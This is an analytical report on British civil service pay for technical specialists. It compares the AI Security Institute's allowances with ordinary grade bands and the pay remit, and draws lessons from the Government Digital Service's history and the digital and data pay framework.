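# Paying technical specialists in British government: the AI Security Institute and other exceptions to civil service pay

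## How civil service pay is set and who can change it

The British civil service pays its staff by grade. Each department has a minimum and maximum salary for every grade, and an engineer normally falls within the same range as a policy adviser of equal rank. This makes it hard to recruit specialists who can earn far more in industry, so departments have found various lawful ways to pay them more. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's research body on risks from advanced AI, has one of the most generous arrangements. Its *Expression of Interest*, an August 2026 advert for AI researchers and engineers, lists a top salary of £145,000, of which £74,605 is base salary and the rest is a technical allowance.

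The base salary at AISI's top level is very probably the ordinary London starting salary for Grade 6, the highest grade below senior management. AISI does not assign civil service grades to its levels, but the base salaries of two lower levels exactly match the London minimums for two lower grades in its parent department. The Northern Ireland Office offered Grade 6 recruits in London between £75,674 and £85,257 in May 2026. An AISI engineer at the top level therefore earns nearly twice what a new Grade 6 elsewhere in Whitehall can expect.

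### Grades and pay bands

Administrative officers (AOs) do clerical and front-line work near the bottom of the grade structure. The next grades up are executive officer (EO), higher executive officer (HEO) and senior executive officer (SEO), followed by Grade 7 and Grade 6, which include experienced specialists and the managers of larger teams. All these grades are called "delegated" because each department sets their pay within central limits. The senior civil service (SCS) starts with deputy directors and rises through directors and directors general to permanent secretaries, who run departments.

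Where recent figures exist, the table uses the pay scales of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department until the 2026 reorganisation. DSIT's London ranges for three grades come from job adverts: *AI Adoption & Preparedness Analyst* (2026) for HEO, a DSIT post listed in Indeed's *Scientist Training Officer jobs* for SEO, and *Lead DevOps Engineer* (2026) for Grade 7. The EO and Grade 6 ranges come from the staff list DSIT published in October 2025. The AO figure is a median across the whole civil service, from Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics*. The SCS bands come from the UK government's *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* (2026). The permanent secretary range is the one recommended in 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Guidance on the Senior Civil Service pay award*.

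| Grade | Annual salary | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative officer (with the assistant grade below) | £28,020 (median) | Whole civil service, 2026 |
| Executive officer | £27,380–£33,765 | DSIT, October 2025 |
| Higher executive officer | £39,850–£43,020 | DSIT, London, May 2026 |
| Senior executive officer | £48,540–£53,970 | DSIT, London, November 2026 |
| Grade 7 | £61,620–£68,570 | DSIT, London, June 2026 |
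| Grade 6 | £67,250–£79,440 | DSIT, October 2025 |
| Deputy director (SCS pay band 1) | £86,000–£117,800 | Central, April 2026 |
| Director (SCS pay band 2) | £105,000–£162,500 | Central, April 2026 |
| Director general (SCS pay band 3) | £135,000–£208,100 | Central, April 2026 |
| Permanent secretary | £155,000–£220,000 | Central, recommended 2025 |

The November figure comes from a newer pay scale than the summer ones, so DSIT's HEO and Grade 7 ranges are probably a few per cent higher by now, but the proportions matter more than the exact figures. A Grade 7 in London who rose from the bottom of the range to the top would gain £6,950, or about 11%, and an HEO would gain 8%. AISI's £145,000 is well above the maximum for a deputy director and about 50% more than the median senior civil servant earns (£95,540, according to Civil Service World).

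Ordinary departments also pay specialist allowances, but on a smaller scale than AISI, whose largest allowance is £70,395. The DSIT analyst post carried an extra £4,440 a year, or £6,270 for someone with a relevant master's degree.

### Who decides

Each department, as the employer, sets pay for its delegated grades. Its secretary of state approves the annual proposal, and its accounting officer (usually the permanent secretary, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending) is responsible for the propriety of the award. The department then negotiates with its trade unions over how to divide the money, but it cannot agree to more than the central limit without further permission.

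The Cabinet Office, which manages the civil service as a whole, publishes that limit each year. The Treasury controls public spending and has overall charge of public sector pay and pensions policy. A department that wants to exceed the limit generally needs the agreement of the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister who also decides whether to approve individual salaries above a threshold (£174,000 in most cases).

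Departments have much less freedom over the pay of the senior civil service (SCS), which the Cabinet Office sets. An independent panel, the Senior Salaries Review Body, makes recommendations every year, but the government can reject them. In 2026 the government accepted only part of the panel's advice. It raised every senior civil servant's base pay by 2.5% and the minimum of each pay band by £5,000. A department that wants to pay a deputy director more than £117,800 must ask the Cabinet Office, even if the salary is far below the Treasury's threshold. For permanent secretaries, the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, assigns each post to a pay tier according to its weight and complexity.

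Recruitment is regulated separately from pay by the Civil Service Commission, an independent body whose principles require departments to appoint on merit after fair and open competition. A candidate who thinks a department has broken these principles can complain to the department and then, if still dissatisfied, to the Commission. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI approached the regulator in 2024 for help in hiring some of the most sought-after people in their field. The Commission could help with the method of appointment but had no power over the salary. A department that wants to hire an expensive specialist quickly may therefore need one permission for the appointment and another, from a different body, for the salary.

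### The annual pay remit

The central limit on delegated pay is called the pay remit. For 2026–27, the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) caps the "increase in remuneration cost" at 3.5%. The cap applies to a department's total pay bill, so one person may get 6% and another 2%, provided the total stays within it. To calculate the increase, the department works out what its expected workforce would cost before the award, adds up everything in the award that raises that cost, and divides this sum by the pre-award cost.

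Departments do use this freedom. In its award for 2025, ONS, the national statistics office, raised its pay bill by 3.75% overall, giving 5.65% to staff at EO and below and 3.25% to everyone from HEO upwards. The overall rise was the most the rules then allowed. *Civil service pay award demonstrates government has "failed to grasp the nettle"*, from the FDA, the senior officials' union, explains that the remit for 2025–26 was 3.25% plus a further 0.5% for purposes such as low pay and scarce skills. ONS put the extra money towards its lower grades, which did little for senior data scientists.

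New allowances and increases to existing ones also count towards the cap. Suppose a small organisation has a pay bill of £20 million. With a cap of 3.5%, it can add £700,000 in the year. If it gives ten engineers a new allowance of £50,000 each, that uses £500,000 and leaves £200,000, enough for a 1% rise across the whole pay bill. Under the ordinary rules, then, a specialist's premium reduces the annual increase available to colleagues, which is hard to justify to a trade union. Consultants and agency staff fall outside the pay bill, so a department can spend a great deal on an outside engineer without any of it counting towards the cap.

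The remit also helps to explain why people stay near the bottom of their pay range. Many public services pay staff a little more for each year of experience, but the Cabinet Office forbids civil service departments to introduce such automatic increases or give staff a contractual right to them. A department could move experienced people up the range, but the cost would come out of the same 3.5%. Usually the minimum and maximum rise each year and each person's pay rises with them, so their position in the range stays roughly the same. For 2026–27 the Cabinet Office has also refused to consider special cases for pay based on capability or performance, apart from its existing scheme of skill-based allowances for digital, data and cyber staff.

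DSIT's *Senior Policy Advisor*, a September 2026 advert, gives a salary range of £44,620 to £52,090 but states that new entrants can expect to join on the minimum. The upper figure is therefore of little use to an outside applicant. Besides saving money, this practice prevents newcomers from joining halfway up the range and earning more than colleagues who have spent years in the post with no means of catching up.

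Civil servants usually need a promotion to get a substantial rise, and for a technical specialist that often means managing people instead of doing technical work. The unions have long complained about this. In 2026 the government gave senior civil servants a form of pay progression linked to performance, worth between £1,000 and £3,000 for a deputy director in the lower part of the band. The FDA union called extending progression to other grades its top pay priority in *Pay progression for Senior Civil Servants is welcome*, after a "lack of meaningful change for two decades". Prospect, the specialists' union, made the same complaint in *Pay Remit is a welcome acknowledgement of cost of living pressures* (2026).

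A department that cannot keep its pay within the remit may submit a pay flexibility case, a business case for paying more. It must show with data that its recruitment or retention problems are exceptional, that they severely threaten its services, and that pay is the cause. It must also show that the extra cost will pay for itself in the medium term, for instance through lower turnover or fewer contractors. This would be much harder for a new research unit, which has no large contractor bill to cut, than for an established IT department that has one.

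In 2026 the Cabinet Office added a faster route for groups of fewer than 500 staff, in which officials can approve a case without asking a minister. It covers only increases less than 1% above the headline figure, so an allowance that nearly doubles someone's base salary would not qualify.

### The pension

The government pays a pension contribution on top of each civil servant's salary. According to DSIT's 2026 job adverts, this is 28.97% of salary, which adds £12,926 a year to the cost of the policy adviser who starts on £44,620. The contribution helps to fund the main civil service pension, which is a defined benefit scheme. It promises employees a retirement income based on their pensionable pay and length of service, rather than a personal pot, so it matters to them how much of their pay is pensionable.

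At AISI the employer pension contribution applies only to base salary. For the engineer on £145,000 it is about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if it applied to the full amount. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security Researcher*, an advert from April 2026, bases its pension figure on a full package of £85,000. However, the later advert and AISI's careers page both give the base-only rule, so it is the safer guide. Employer pension contributions do not count towards the pay remit, whoever receives them.

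### What AISI is, and who employs its staff

AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and took the name AI Safety Institute later that year. According to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the government launched the institute at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety because it wanted technical expertise at the heart of government. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the responsible secretary of state, told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's concern with security risks, such as cyber-attacks and the use of AI to develop biological weapons.

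The AI Security Institute (AISI) is legally part of DSIT and describes itself as a directorate of the department. An arm's-length body, which a department funds but does not run from day to day, would have more independence, though the pay remit covers most of those bodies too. AISI's direct employees are civil servants, so the rules in this section are the starting point for their pay. In March 2026, for example, DSIT's *Strategy Lead*, an advert for a non-technical post within AISI, offered £54,415, the bottom of the department's ordinary Grade 7 scale.

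It is not entirely clear which department now employs AISI's staff. In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and shared out its functions. The government's official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, states that responsibility for AISI "will move to the Cabinet Office". Two days later, the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* said it would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new body that contains 10 Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office. The two statements are compatible, but neither gives a date for transferring staff. In August, Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that MPs were asking where DSIT's teams would end up.

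*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026) suggests that the Cabinet Office was handling AISI's senior appointments by September. DSIT was still advertising its own vacancies that month, but warned that the posts would end up in one of the new departments. On 30 November, AISI's website still listed it as part of DSIT at the foot of de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Most likely, the Cabinet Office has taken over, or is taking over, responsibility for AISI, while at least some of its staff remain on DSIT contracts and pay scales.

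The change could affect base salaries, since the two departments pay differently. In March 2026, DSIT's Grade 7 scale began at £54,415, while the equivalent in the Cabinet Office's *Organogram of Staff Roles & Salaries* began at £57,204. If the Cabinet Office raises the incoming staff to its own rates, the cost will count towards its pay remit, although a reorganisation of departments is one of the grounds for a pay flexibility case.

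## Staffing a technical unit from outside: the Government Digital Service from 2011

In 2011, long before AISI existed, the Cabinet Office set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) to take over the government's websites and improve online services such as car tax and student loans. GDS recruited a large team of technical specialists from outside the civil service, including designers and software developers, to do work that departments had mostly bought from big IT suppliers. It paid its leaders well by civil service standards but seems to have hired its developers on an ordinary pay band with no supplement.

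### The Lane Fox review

In 2010 Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office, asked the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox to review Directgov, the government's main website for the public. In *Directgov 2010 and Beyond*, Lane Fox (2010) recommended replacing hundreds of departmental websites with a single one, run by a new team in the Cabinet Office. The head of that team would have "absolute authority" over how every government service looked and worked online, and the power to direct all online spending. She estimated that moving 30% of the public's dealings with government services online would save more than £1.3 billion a year.

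The letter contains very little about staff and nothing about pay, but Lane Fox recommended advertising the top job outside the civil service as soon as possible, and Maude agreed. In *Francis Maude's reply to Martha Lane Fox's letter*, Maude (2010) told her that officials were already starting to recruit an executive director, although ministers had not yet formally accepted her other proposals.

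### The first recruits

The technical team started work before it had a permanent head. According to GDS's own history, *A GDS Story 2011*, four people moved into a government building near Waterloo station in January 2011 to build a prototype of the single website. One of them, Tom Loosemore, had helped Lane Fox with her review. Eleven more joined from February. The team was short-staffed throughout, but it finished the prototype in 12 weeks for £261,000 and put it online in May. Leisa Reichelt, a user research specialist, publicly criticised the team for not hiring a user experience lead, and GDS later hired her to run its user research.

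The government advertised the top job in April and gave it to Mike Bracken, who ran digital development at the Guardian newspaper. Silicon UK's *Mike Bracken Appointed Government Digital Director* put the salary at £142,000, nearly as much as the prime minister's. When Bracken arrived in July, GDS already had more than 100 staff, because it had absorbed Directgov and several smaller teams. Most of these staff had to reapply for jobs in the new organisation that summer. GDS therefore always included people from inside government, and some of the resentment it caused came from people who had lost digital jobs there.

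Bracken began hiring in earnest in October 2011 with a blog post, *The second lever*. GDS wanted developers, product managers, interaction designers, technical architects and people to run its web servers. Bracken argued that these specialists would cost very little compared with what they could save. Government services had received at least 693 million phone calls in 2009–10, at an average cost of more than £6 each. The services themselves judged over 150 million of those calls avoidable, which puts the cost of avoidable calls at about £900 million a year.

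### What GDS paid

*Jobs on offer* (Collins, 2011) reported salaries of £59,000 to £90,000 for these posts. The true salaries may have been lower. In February 2012 GDS advertised developer jobs with a "total package" of up to £73,000, and a reader of its *A simple guide to applying for a job at the GDS* (2012) asked what that meant. A GDS deputy director replied that the figure included the employer's pension contribution, and that the jobs were in Band A, which in the Cabinet Office covers Grades 7 and 6. Another reader called this "very naughty" and said it had put them off applying.

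Band A ran from £44,743 to £60,484 in March 2013, according to the Cabinet Office's *Independent Office staff and salary data* (2013), which covers small offices attached to the department. If GDS used the same scale, a developer at the top would have needed a pension contribution of about £12,500, or 21% of salary, to reach £73,000. That rate is plausible, so the offer was very probably normal for the grade. AISI's £145,000, by contrast, does not include the pension.

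GDS's leaders did much better. The Cabinet Office (2015) listed these salaries for March of that year:

| Post | Grade | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Bracken, head of GDS | Director | £155,000–£159,999 |
| Liam Maxwell, the government's chief technology officer | Director | £140,000–£144,999 |
| Stephen Foreshew-Cain, GDS director of operations | Director | £120,000–£124,999 |
| Most other Cabinet Office directors, excluding lawyers who draft legislation | Director | £85,000–£109,999 |
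| Permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office | Permanent secretary | £160,000–£164,999 |

Bracken earned more than several directors general, who were a grade higher, and only about £5,000 less than the head of the department. The Cabinet Office also paid a high salary to its director in charge of major projects, who earned between £160,000 and £164,999 in September 2012 (Cabinet Office, 2013). The pay band for directors is very wide, which probably let the Cabinet Office pay a few senior outsiders a market salary. It had much less flexibility with developers, whose band stopped at about £60,000.

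### Why people came

The work itself was the main attraction. Millions of people would use whatever the team built, and one of Bracken's early recruits asked how often anyone gets the chance to "digitise a G7 economy". A designer who left in 2015 wrote, in a post quoted in ITPro's *Four more GDS execs leave Whitehall*, that government offered "a chance to do real design work" in an industry obsessed with novelty.

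After the first recruitment round, GDS reported that applicants were unsure what a typical day and the offices were like, and whether the equipment and software were up to date. It added a section to its website to answer them. Its developers could use open-source software, release rough versions early and improve them every week or two, which was still unusual in Whitehall.

The hiring process put people off. Applicants had to fill in a long form showing how they met each of the civil service "competencies", such as leadership and teamwork, and the rules prevented GDS from looking at their CVs. One reader predicted that no excellent person would ever get through it. Less than three weeks after publishing its guide to the form, GDS announced in *Trying out a new application process for developers at GDS* (2012) that it would ask for just a CV and a written statement. GDS later changed the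 process again. *Applying for a job at GDS* (2015) explained that, until recently, every candidate had still had to describe exactly how they met each competency.

Maude's support mattered as much as any of this, at least to GDS's leaders. An outsider who has never worked in government has little chance of overruling a permanent secretary without a minister's help. Maude backed GDS against other departments and gave it control over their IT spending. In a farewell post republished in The Mandarin's *Mike Bracken* (2015), Bracken thanked Maude and Lane Fox for their "unwavering support".

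### Growth and temporary staff

GDS nearly quadrupled in size in four years. The figures in the table come from *Digital transformation in government* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's independent spending auditor.

| Financial year | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 173 | £19.8 million |
| 2012–13 | 228 | £36.9 million |
| 2013–14 | 345 | £61.4 million |
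| 2014–15 | 493 | £90.8 million |
| 2015–16 | 653 | £96.2 million |

These totals include interim staff as well as civil servants. GDS kept no data on interims before March 2015, but estimated that they had made up around 20% of the workforce until then. Their share peaked at 41%, or roughly 270 people, between January and March 2016, after the government had promised GDS £455 million over four years and it needed staff quickly. The totals also do not separate permanent civil servants from those on fixed-term contracts, so GDS may have had fewer permanent staff than civil servants.

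GDS sometimes contracted a whole team at once. A notice on Contracts Finder (2016), the government's register of contracts, shows that GDS paid the software consultancy ThoughtWorks £3,040,126 for six months' work by programme managers, business analysts and developers in 2014. That was about 3% of GDS's budget for the year.

Managers knew that permanent recruitment was not working well enough. The *GDS business plan April 2014 to March 2015* includes a proposal to the Civil Service Commission for a "new approach" to it. Two years later, Civil Service World reported in *Shortage of civil service skills forces GDS to 'rely heavily'* that the shortage still forced GDS to rely heavily on temporary staff. The government eventually responded by paying digital staff across all departments according to their skills.

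### Friction with departments

Departments needed GDS's approval for any digital spending above £100,000, and GDS could stop them from signing long contracts with a single large supplier. It also took away their websites. This made enemies. Hill (2016), in an article marking five years of GDS, quotes Maude describing the reform as a "war of movement" inside the civil service and the new recruits as "all these weird hippies". Bracken tried to move faster than opponents could follow.

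Departments also complained to the auditors that GDS's standards were vague and that it was hard to predict how GDS would interpret them. Requests for £1 million or less took up 47% of the time that GDS staff spent on spending approvals in 2015–16, but produced only 1% of the savings. GDS and the other organisations involved in a new system for paying farm subsidies struggled to work together. Nevertheless, several departments thought that GDS's disruptive early role had helped them.

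### The departures of 2015 and 2016

Maude left the government in 2015. In August Bracken announced that he was leaving too, and the Cabinet Office said it would reconsider how to organise GDS, according to Civil Service World's *GDS boss Mike Bracken to step down in September* (2015). Pearson, of the Institute for Government think tank, wrote in *Where next for digital transformation?* that Foreshew-Cain took over as head a week later and named four more members of the leadership team who were leaving. Bracken became chief digital officer of the Co-op, the retail and funerals group, and soon hired Loosemore, the design director Ben Terrett, the strategy director Russell Davies and a technical architect from GDS, according to Civil Service World's *Ex-GDS boss Mike Bracken gets old team back together*. Reichelt went to the Australian government's new digital office.

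Ten senior civil servants left GDS in the year to April 2016, when it had 21 senior posts. Before 2015, only one had left. These figures come from a BBC freedom of information request, reported in *GDS suffering brain drain* (Flood, 2017). The request did not establish how many of the ten had moved to other parts of government.

Pay does not seem to have been the main reason for leaving, although the Co-op may well have offered more. In his parting blog post, Loosemore blamed the civil service for not recognising that it needed to reinvent itself, and promised to return if it ever did. Others feared that John Manzoni, the new chief executive of the civil service, would hand control of digital work back to departments. That did not happen, but Foreshew-Cain lasted less than a year as head of GDS. His successor, Kevin Cunnington, came from the Department for Work and Pensions, one of the departments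 that GDS was supposed to change.

Manzoni (2016), in *From John Manzoni*, credited Foreshew-Cain with turning GDS into "a mature operational organisation" after its start-up years. People who enjoy starting an organisation often don't want to run a mature one, so some turnover was probably inevitable. But half the leadership left at about the same time, and they must have taken with them much of what they knew about getting things done in Whitehall.

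### Was it a success?

GDS's defenders point first to GOV.UK, the single government website. It opened in October 2012, less than two years after the first four people started on the prototype, and had absorbed the departments' sites by the end of 2014. The government's own farewell, *Mike Bracken set to move on from GDS*, noted that the United States and Australia had modelled digital units on GDS. *Becoming the world's leading digital government*, published by Public Digital, a consultancy founded by former GDS leaders, says Britain ranked first in the United Nations' ranking for online government within five years.

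The National Audit Office agreed that GDS had changed how the government approached technology. GDS reported that its controls had cut IT spending by £1.3 billion over the five years to April 2016, more than four times its total budget for the period. Those savings came from GDS's power to refuse spending, so they are only indirect evidence that hiring good developers was worthwhile.

The auditors were much less impressed by GDS's attempt to redesign 25 major services. Of the 22 with usable data, only 12 had a positive net present value, meaning that expected benefits exceeded costs after adjusting both for timing. In nearly two-thirds of the services, the redesign improved the website but not the old computer systems behind it. Verify, GDS's system for proving identity online, attracted fewer departments than planned. Computer Weekly's *Can GDS avoid becoming just another Whitehall silo?*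 called the audit report "scathing".

Kattel and Takala's *Dynamic capabilities in the public sector*, which draws on interviews with current and former staff, offers a more sympathetic explanation for GDS's later troubles. It argues that GDS spread its skills across government so successfully that it undermined its own position. This fits the evidence fairly well, because once departments had their own digital teams, they had less need of a central one telling them what to do. Neither side disputes that GDS hired capable people, but they disagree about how much those people could change outside GDS.

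### What carries over to AI

An AI unit can copy GDS's shorter application form and its practice of hiring a few respected practitioners first and letting them produce something quickly. Good tools matter at least as much, but for AI researchers they include large amounts of computing power, which costs far more than new laptops.

GDS also shows the risk of depending on one minister and on a small group of leaders who may all leave together. AISI is less exposed to the loss of a minister, since it has already outlasted the government that created it. Unlike GDS, it has no veto over other departments' spending, so it has given them less reason to resent it.

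Bracken could compare the cost of a developer with a huge bill for phone calls and IT contracts, but a research unit like AISI has no similar savings to offer the Treasury.

The biggest difference between GDS and AISI is how much private employers pay. The best clue to the gap in GDS's time is an anonymous comment under Bracken's 2011 post, by someone who had left the public sector for an immediate 26% rise. If that was typical, a developer who joined GDS gave up about a fifth of a private salary, and a supplement of around £15,700 would have closed the gap even at the top of Band A. AISI's largest allowance is more than four times that, but salary and allowance together are still unlikely to match what a leading AI company would offer the same person. GDS competed with employers like the Guardian and the Co-op, and could make up much of the difference with interesting work.

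## Paying digital staff by assessed skill

GDS hired its first developers on an ordinary pay band. In June 2026 it advertised for senior developers in London on up to £90,495, while the ordinary London scale for their grade in DSIT, then its parent department, stopped at £68,570. The difference comes from the digital and data pay framework, a cross-government scheme that pays specialists an allowance based on their assessed skill. Officials call this capability-based pay, and the framework is the only such scheme that departments can currently apply to join. It can raise pay considerably, but departments apply it so unevenly that it is hard to tell whether it has made hiring easier.

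### From job to salary

The department first matches the job to a role and level, such as senior or principal software developer, in the Government Digital and Data Capability Framework, which lists digital jobs and the skills each one needs. Only roles that departments find hard to fill qualify for an allowance.

The Home Office then assesses each candidate's skills, following the steps in its guide for applicants, *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)*. Candidates who pass the interview receive a provisional offer, which they must accept before the assessment begins. They then have ten working days to rate themselves online against six skills listed in the advert, with evidence for each. The Home Office takes up to ten more working days to decide what level the evidence supports. Security checks go ahead at the same time, so the assessment need not delay the start date.

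The assessment result determines the person's total pay, up to a maximum for the grade. Outside recruits start on the minimum base salary, as usual, and the allowance makes up the difference. In 2026–27 a Grade 7 outside London has a base salary of £62,732 and can receive an allowance of up to £17,668, for a maximum total of £80,400.

The government does not publish the formula that converts a score into pay. The best guide is a separate scheme with its own published rates, which the Home Office explains in *What is the Recruitment Retention Allowance (RRA)?* Someone who is only competent in the role gets no allowance. A Grade 7 data specialist gets £4,261 as a "practitioner", £7,102 as an "expert" and £9,950 as a "guru", a rating that requires influence across the profession and industry. A senior specialist known as the head of role approves each rating.

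Only the base salary counts towards the pension. The Home Office's framework allowance is not contractual, and the department can reduce or withdraw it at any time. A Ministry of Justice job advert, *Principal Software Developer*, describes that ministry's version as temporary. Departments review the allowance every year, and Government Digital and Data's *Research your new role* tells applicants to expect an annual assessment against the skills in the catalogue. In principle, a specialist's pay can therefore fall without a change of job.

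Anyone who moves to a role that does not qualify loses the allowance, which can cancel most of the pay rise from a promotion. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Senior Developer* (2026), a Grade 7 developer in London could start on £63,343 plus an allowance of up to £10,532, a total of £73,875. Grade 6 at the ministry starts at £75,674. If a developer on the full allowance was promoted to a Grade 6 policy job, base salary would rise by £12,331 but total pay by only £1,799. The whole of the new salary would count towards the pension, which partly compensates for the lost allowance. Still, a good developer has much less financial reason than before to give up technical work for management.

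### A senior developer at GDS

The Government Digital Service's *Senior Developer* (2026) advertised three Grade 7 posts. Someone hired from a private company to work in London would get the grade minimum of £61,620 as base salary, plus an allowance that depends on capability. The allowance ranges from £4,158 to £28,875, bringing total pay to between £65,778 and £90,495.

If the assessment puts this developer exactly halfway up the range, the package looks like this:

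| Item | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| Base salary | £61,620 |
| Specialist allowance | £16,517 |
| Total salary | £78,137 |
| Employer pension contribution (28.97% of base) | £17,851 |

The developer earns £9,567 more than the top of DSIT's ordinary scale for the grade. The pension figure is correct only if GDS leaves the allowance out of the calculation, as the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice do. Including it would cost GDS another £4,785 a year. Outside London the same job pays between £59,510 and £80,541, with a base salary of £56,850.

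### How a department joins

The framework dates from about 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Government digital pay framework being revalorised to meet market trends*. It first covered six roles: software developer, infrastructure engineer, technical architect, security architect, data scientist and service designer. Departments could offer people in these roles up to £10,000 a year above ordinary civil service pay if they were at SEO level or higher.

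A department that wants to join must write a business case and agree it with the reward team in GDS. According to a GDS job advert on the website of Manchester Digital, a trade body for technology firms, the team checks each department's data and estimated savings, then advises the department on how to assess staff. The Government Chief People Officer, the civil service's head of human resources, makes the final decision, as long as the jobs match the agreed roles.

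The Cabinet Office does not count these allowances towards the annual cap on pay rises, which gives them a great advantage over ordinary allowances. In return, the department must usually fund them by employing fewer contractors and other temporary staff, although the Cabinet Office may also accept clear evidence that the allowances will avoid future costs.

The average digital contractor costs the public sector £182,000 a year and the average permanent employee £61,000, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review*, published in January 2025. Replacing one contractor with an employee would save about £121,000 a year, enough to pay seven people the £16,517 allowance in the example. The averages cover different mixes of jobs, so the true saving may be smaller.

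Thirty-five organisations had joined the scheme by early 2024. In May 2026 Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary, told MPs the number was 36, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). A net gain of one organisation in more than two years is very slow growth for a scheme the government wants every department to use.

### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the government approved an updated framework for all departments, according to the Government Digital Service's *Digital, data and AI specialists*. Departments could still choose whether to adopt it. The maximum salary below the senior civil service rose by £15,000 to £110,000 for the hardest jobs to fill. Cat Little, the civil service's chief operating officer, told MPs in a letter that this was the first increase since 2016 (Trendall, 2025, *Growing digital profession will help government shed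 7,000 contractors, Little tells MPs*). The old maximum must therefore be older than the framework. The 16% increase over nine years was well below inflation.

The 2026–27 rules added roles from the cyber security profession. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2025 to 2026* had mentioned cyber staff, but listed only roles from the digital and data catalogue as eligible. The Cabinet Office would not consider other kinds of capability-based pay in 2025–26, so departments could not design a similar scheme for economists or civil engineers, for example.

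In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise government spending, Mian (2026) said that GDS would introduce digital pay reforms by the final quarter of 2026–27 (January to March 2027). The reforms are meant to make the government more competitive for specialist digital and AI roles, but the letter contains no new pay rates. GDS had also planned to launch a wider workforce strategy in June 2026, but by July the deadline had moved to the end of the year. The government broke up DSIT that summer, which may delay both the pay reforms and the strategy.

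### Has it made hiring easier?

Digital recruitment got much worse during roughly the first four years of the framework. The civil service filled around 80% of the digital jobs it advertised in 2020 but an average of about 50% in 2024, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The National Audit Office had already found that 37% of digital recruitment campaigns were failing, as reported in Civil Service World's *Civil service’s digital skills gap is ‘getting worse’ and threatening reforms*. The office also counted 4,100 vacancies in October 2022, up from 3,900 in April.

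This does not show that the framework failed, because recruitment might have been even worse without the allowances. The auditors described private demand for digital skills as unprecedented. The government does not seem to have published a fair test of the framework, which would compare how recruitment changed in departments that joined and in similar ones that did not.

The review's figures on pay are more informative. They show how far average civil service pay falls short of private pay for eight roles:

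| Role | Shortfall | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure engineer | £5,000 | 9% |
| Software developer | £5,000 | 10% |
| Test engineer | £15,000 | 27% |
| Cyber specialist | £23,000 | 35% |
| Product manager | £25,000 | 35% |
| DevOps engineer (who automates the release and running of software) | £25,000 | 35% |
| Technical architect | £30,000 | 36% |
| Business analyst | £24,000 | 37% |

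Infrastructure engineers and software developers have by far the smallest gaps, and both were on the framework's original list of six. Technical architects were also on the list, but they have one of the largest gaps in the table. The framework's allowances probably helped developers and clearly did not do enough for architects, but saying more would require figures from before 2020.

These estimates are rough. UKDayOne, a project that develops science and technology policy ideas, put the gap for technical architects at only £17,000, according to *Uncompetitive tech salaries hindering recruitment, retention* (Markson, 2025). But nobody disputes that the civil service pays less, and the gap is wider in some senior jobs. According to the government's own plan for digital services, quoted in *Government's plans to address civil service digital skills gap welcomed* (Horton, 2025), the civil service's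 heads of information security earn 40% less on average than their private sector counterparts.

More recent vacancy figures are patchy. About 11.2% of the Cabinet Office's digital posts were vacant in January 2024, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in StreetGuide's *Cabinet Office* (2024), and the government was aiming for 10% by 2025. In cyber security, Trendall reported 251 vacancies and 295 contractors across departments in 2023, leaving a third of all posts without a permanent employee.

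Turnover is between 6% and 15% a year, and some of those who leave only move to other public bodies. The review suggests that turnover is low partly because departments rarely remove poor performers, and that the best people leave because nobody rewards them. The framework can help only a little with these problems because it pays people for their skills, so a highly skilled developer who achieves nothing all year could still score well.

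The size of the digital workforce is uncertain. Little told MPs in April 2025 that around 6% of civil servants worked in digital jobs, but a committee letter published by UK Parliament gives 5.5% for the same month, and Mian put it at about 5% in July 2026. The officials were probably counting different groups of staff, since the workforce is unlikely to have shrunk by a sixth in 15 months. All three figures are far below the government's target of 10% by 2030.

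The costs are easier to see than the benefits. The Ministry of Justice spent £22 million more on pay for its technology staff in 2022–23 than in the previous year, and its accounts attributed much of the increase to the framework. But Mian told MPs that departments could together save £105.5 million a year by adopting the framework and replacing contractors with permanent staff. That figure is a modelled estimate and depends on departments actually replacing the contractors.

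### Departments bidding against each other

Each department decides how much of the common framework to use, and their choices differ widely, even though a common framework ought to stop them from competing for the same people. The table compares what a new Grade 7 recruit to a qualifying role, such as senior developer, could earn in London in 2026.

| Employer | Base salary | Highest possible total |
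|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | £61,620 | £90,495 |
| Home Office | £66,732 | £80,400 |
| Ministry of Justice | £63,343 | £73,875 |

The Home Office total assumes that the department's maximum for the grade is the same everywhere, as its guide implies. A first-rate developer could earn £16,620 more at GDS than at the Ministry of Justice for similar work at the same grade in the same city. Promotion within the ministry would not necessarily close the gap, because a new principal developer there, at Grade 6, could earn at most £87,875.

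Smaller bodies can pay less. In June 2026 the Insolvency Service offered a senior developer in Cardiff a starting salary of £48,429 plus a temporary payment of £5,500, according to Government Recruitment's *Senior Developer* (2026). The total of £53,929 was more than £5,500 below GDS's minimum for a senior developer outside London, though the post may have been a grade lower.

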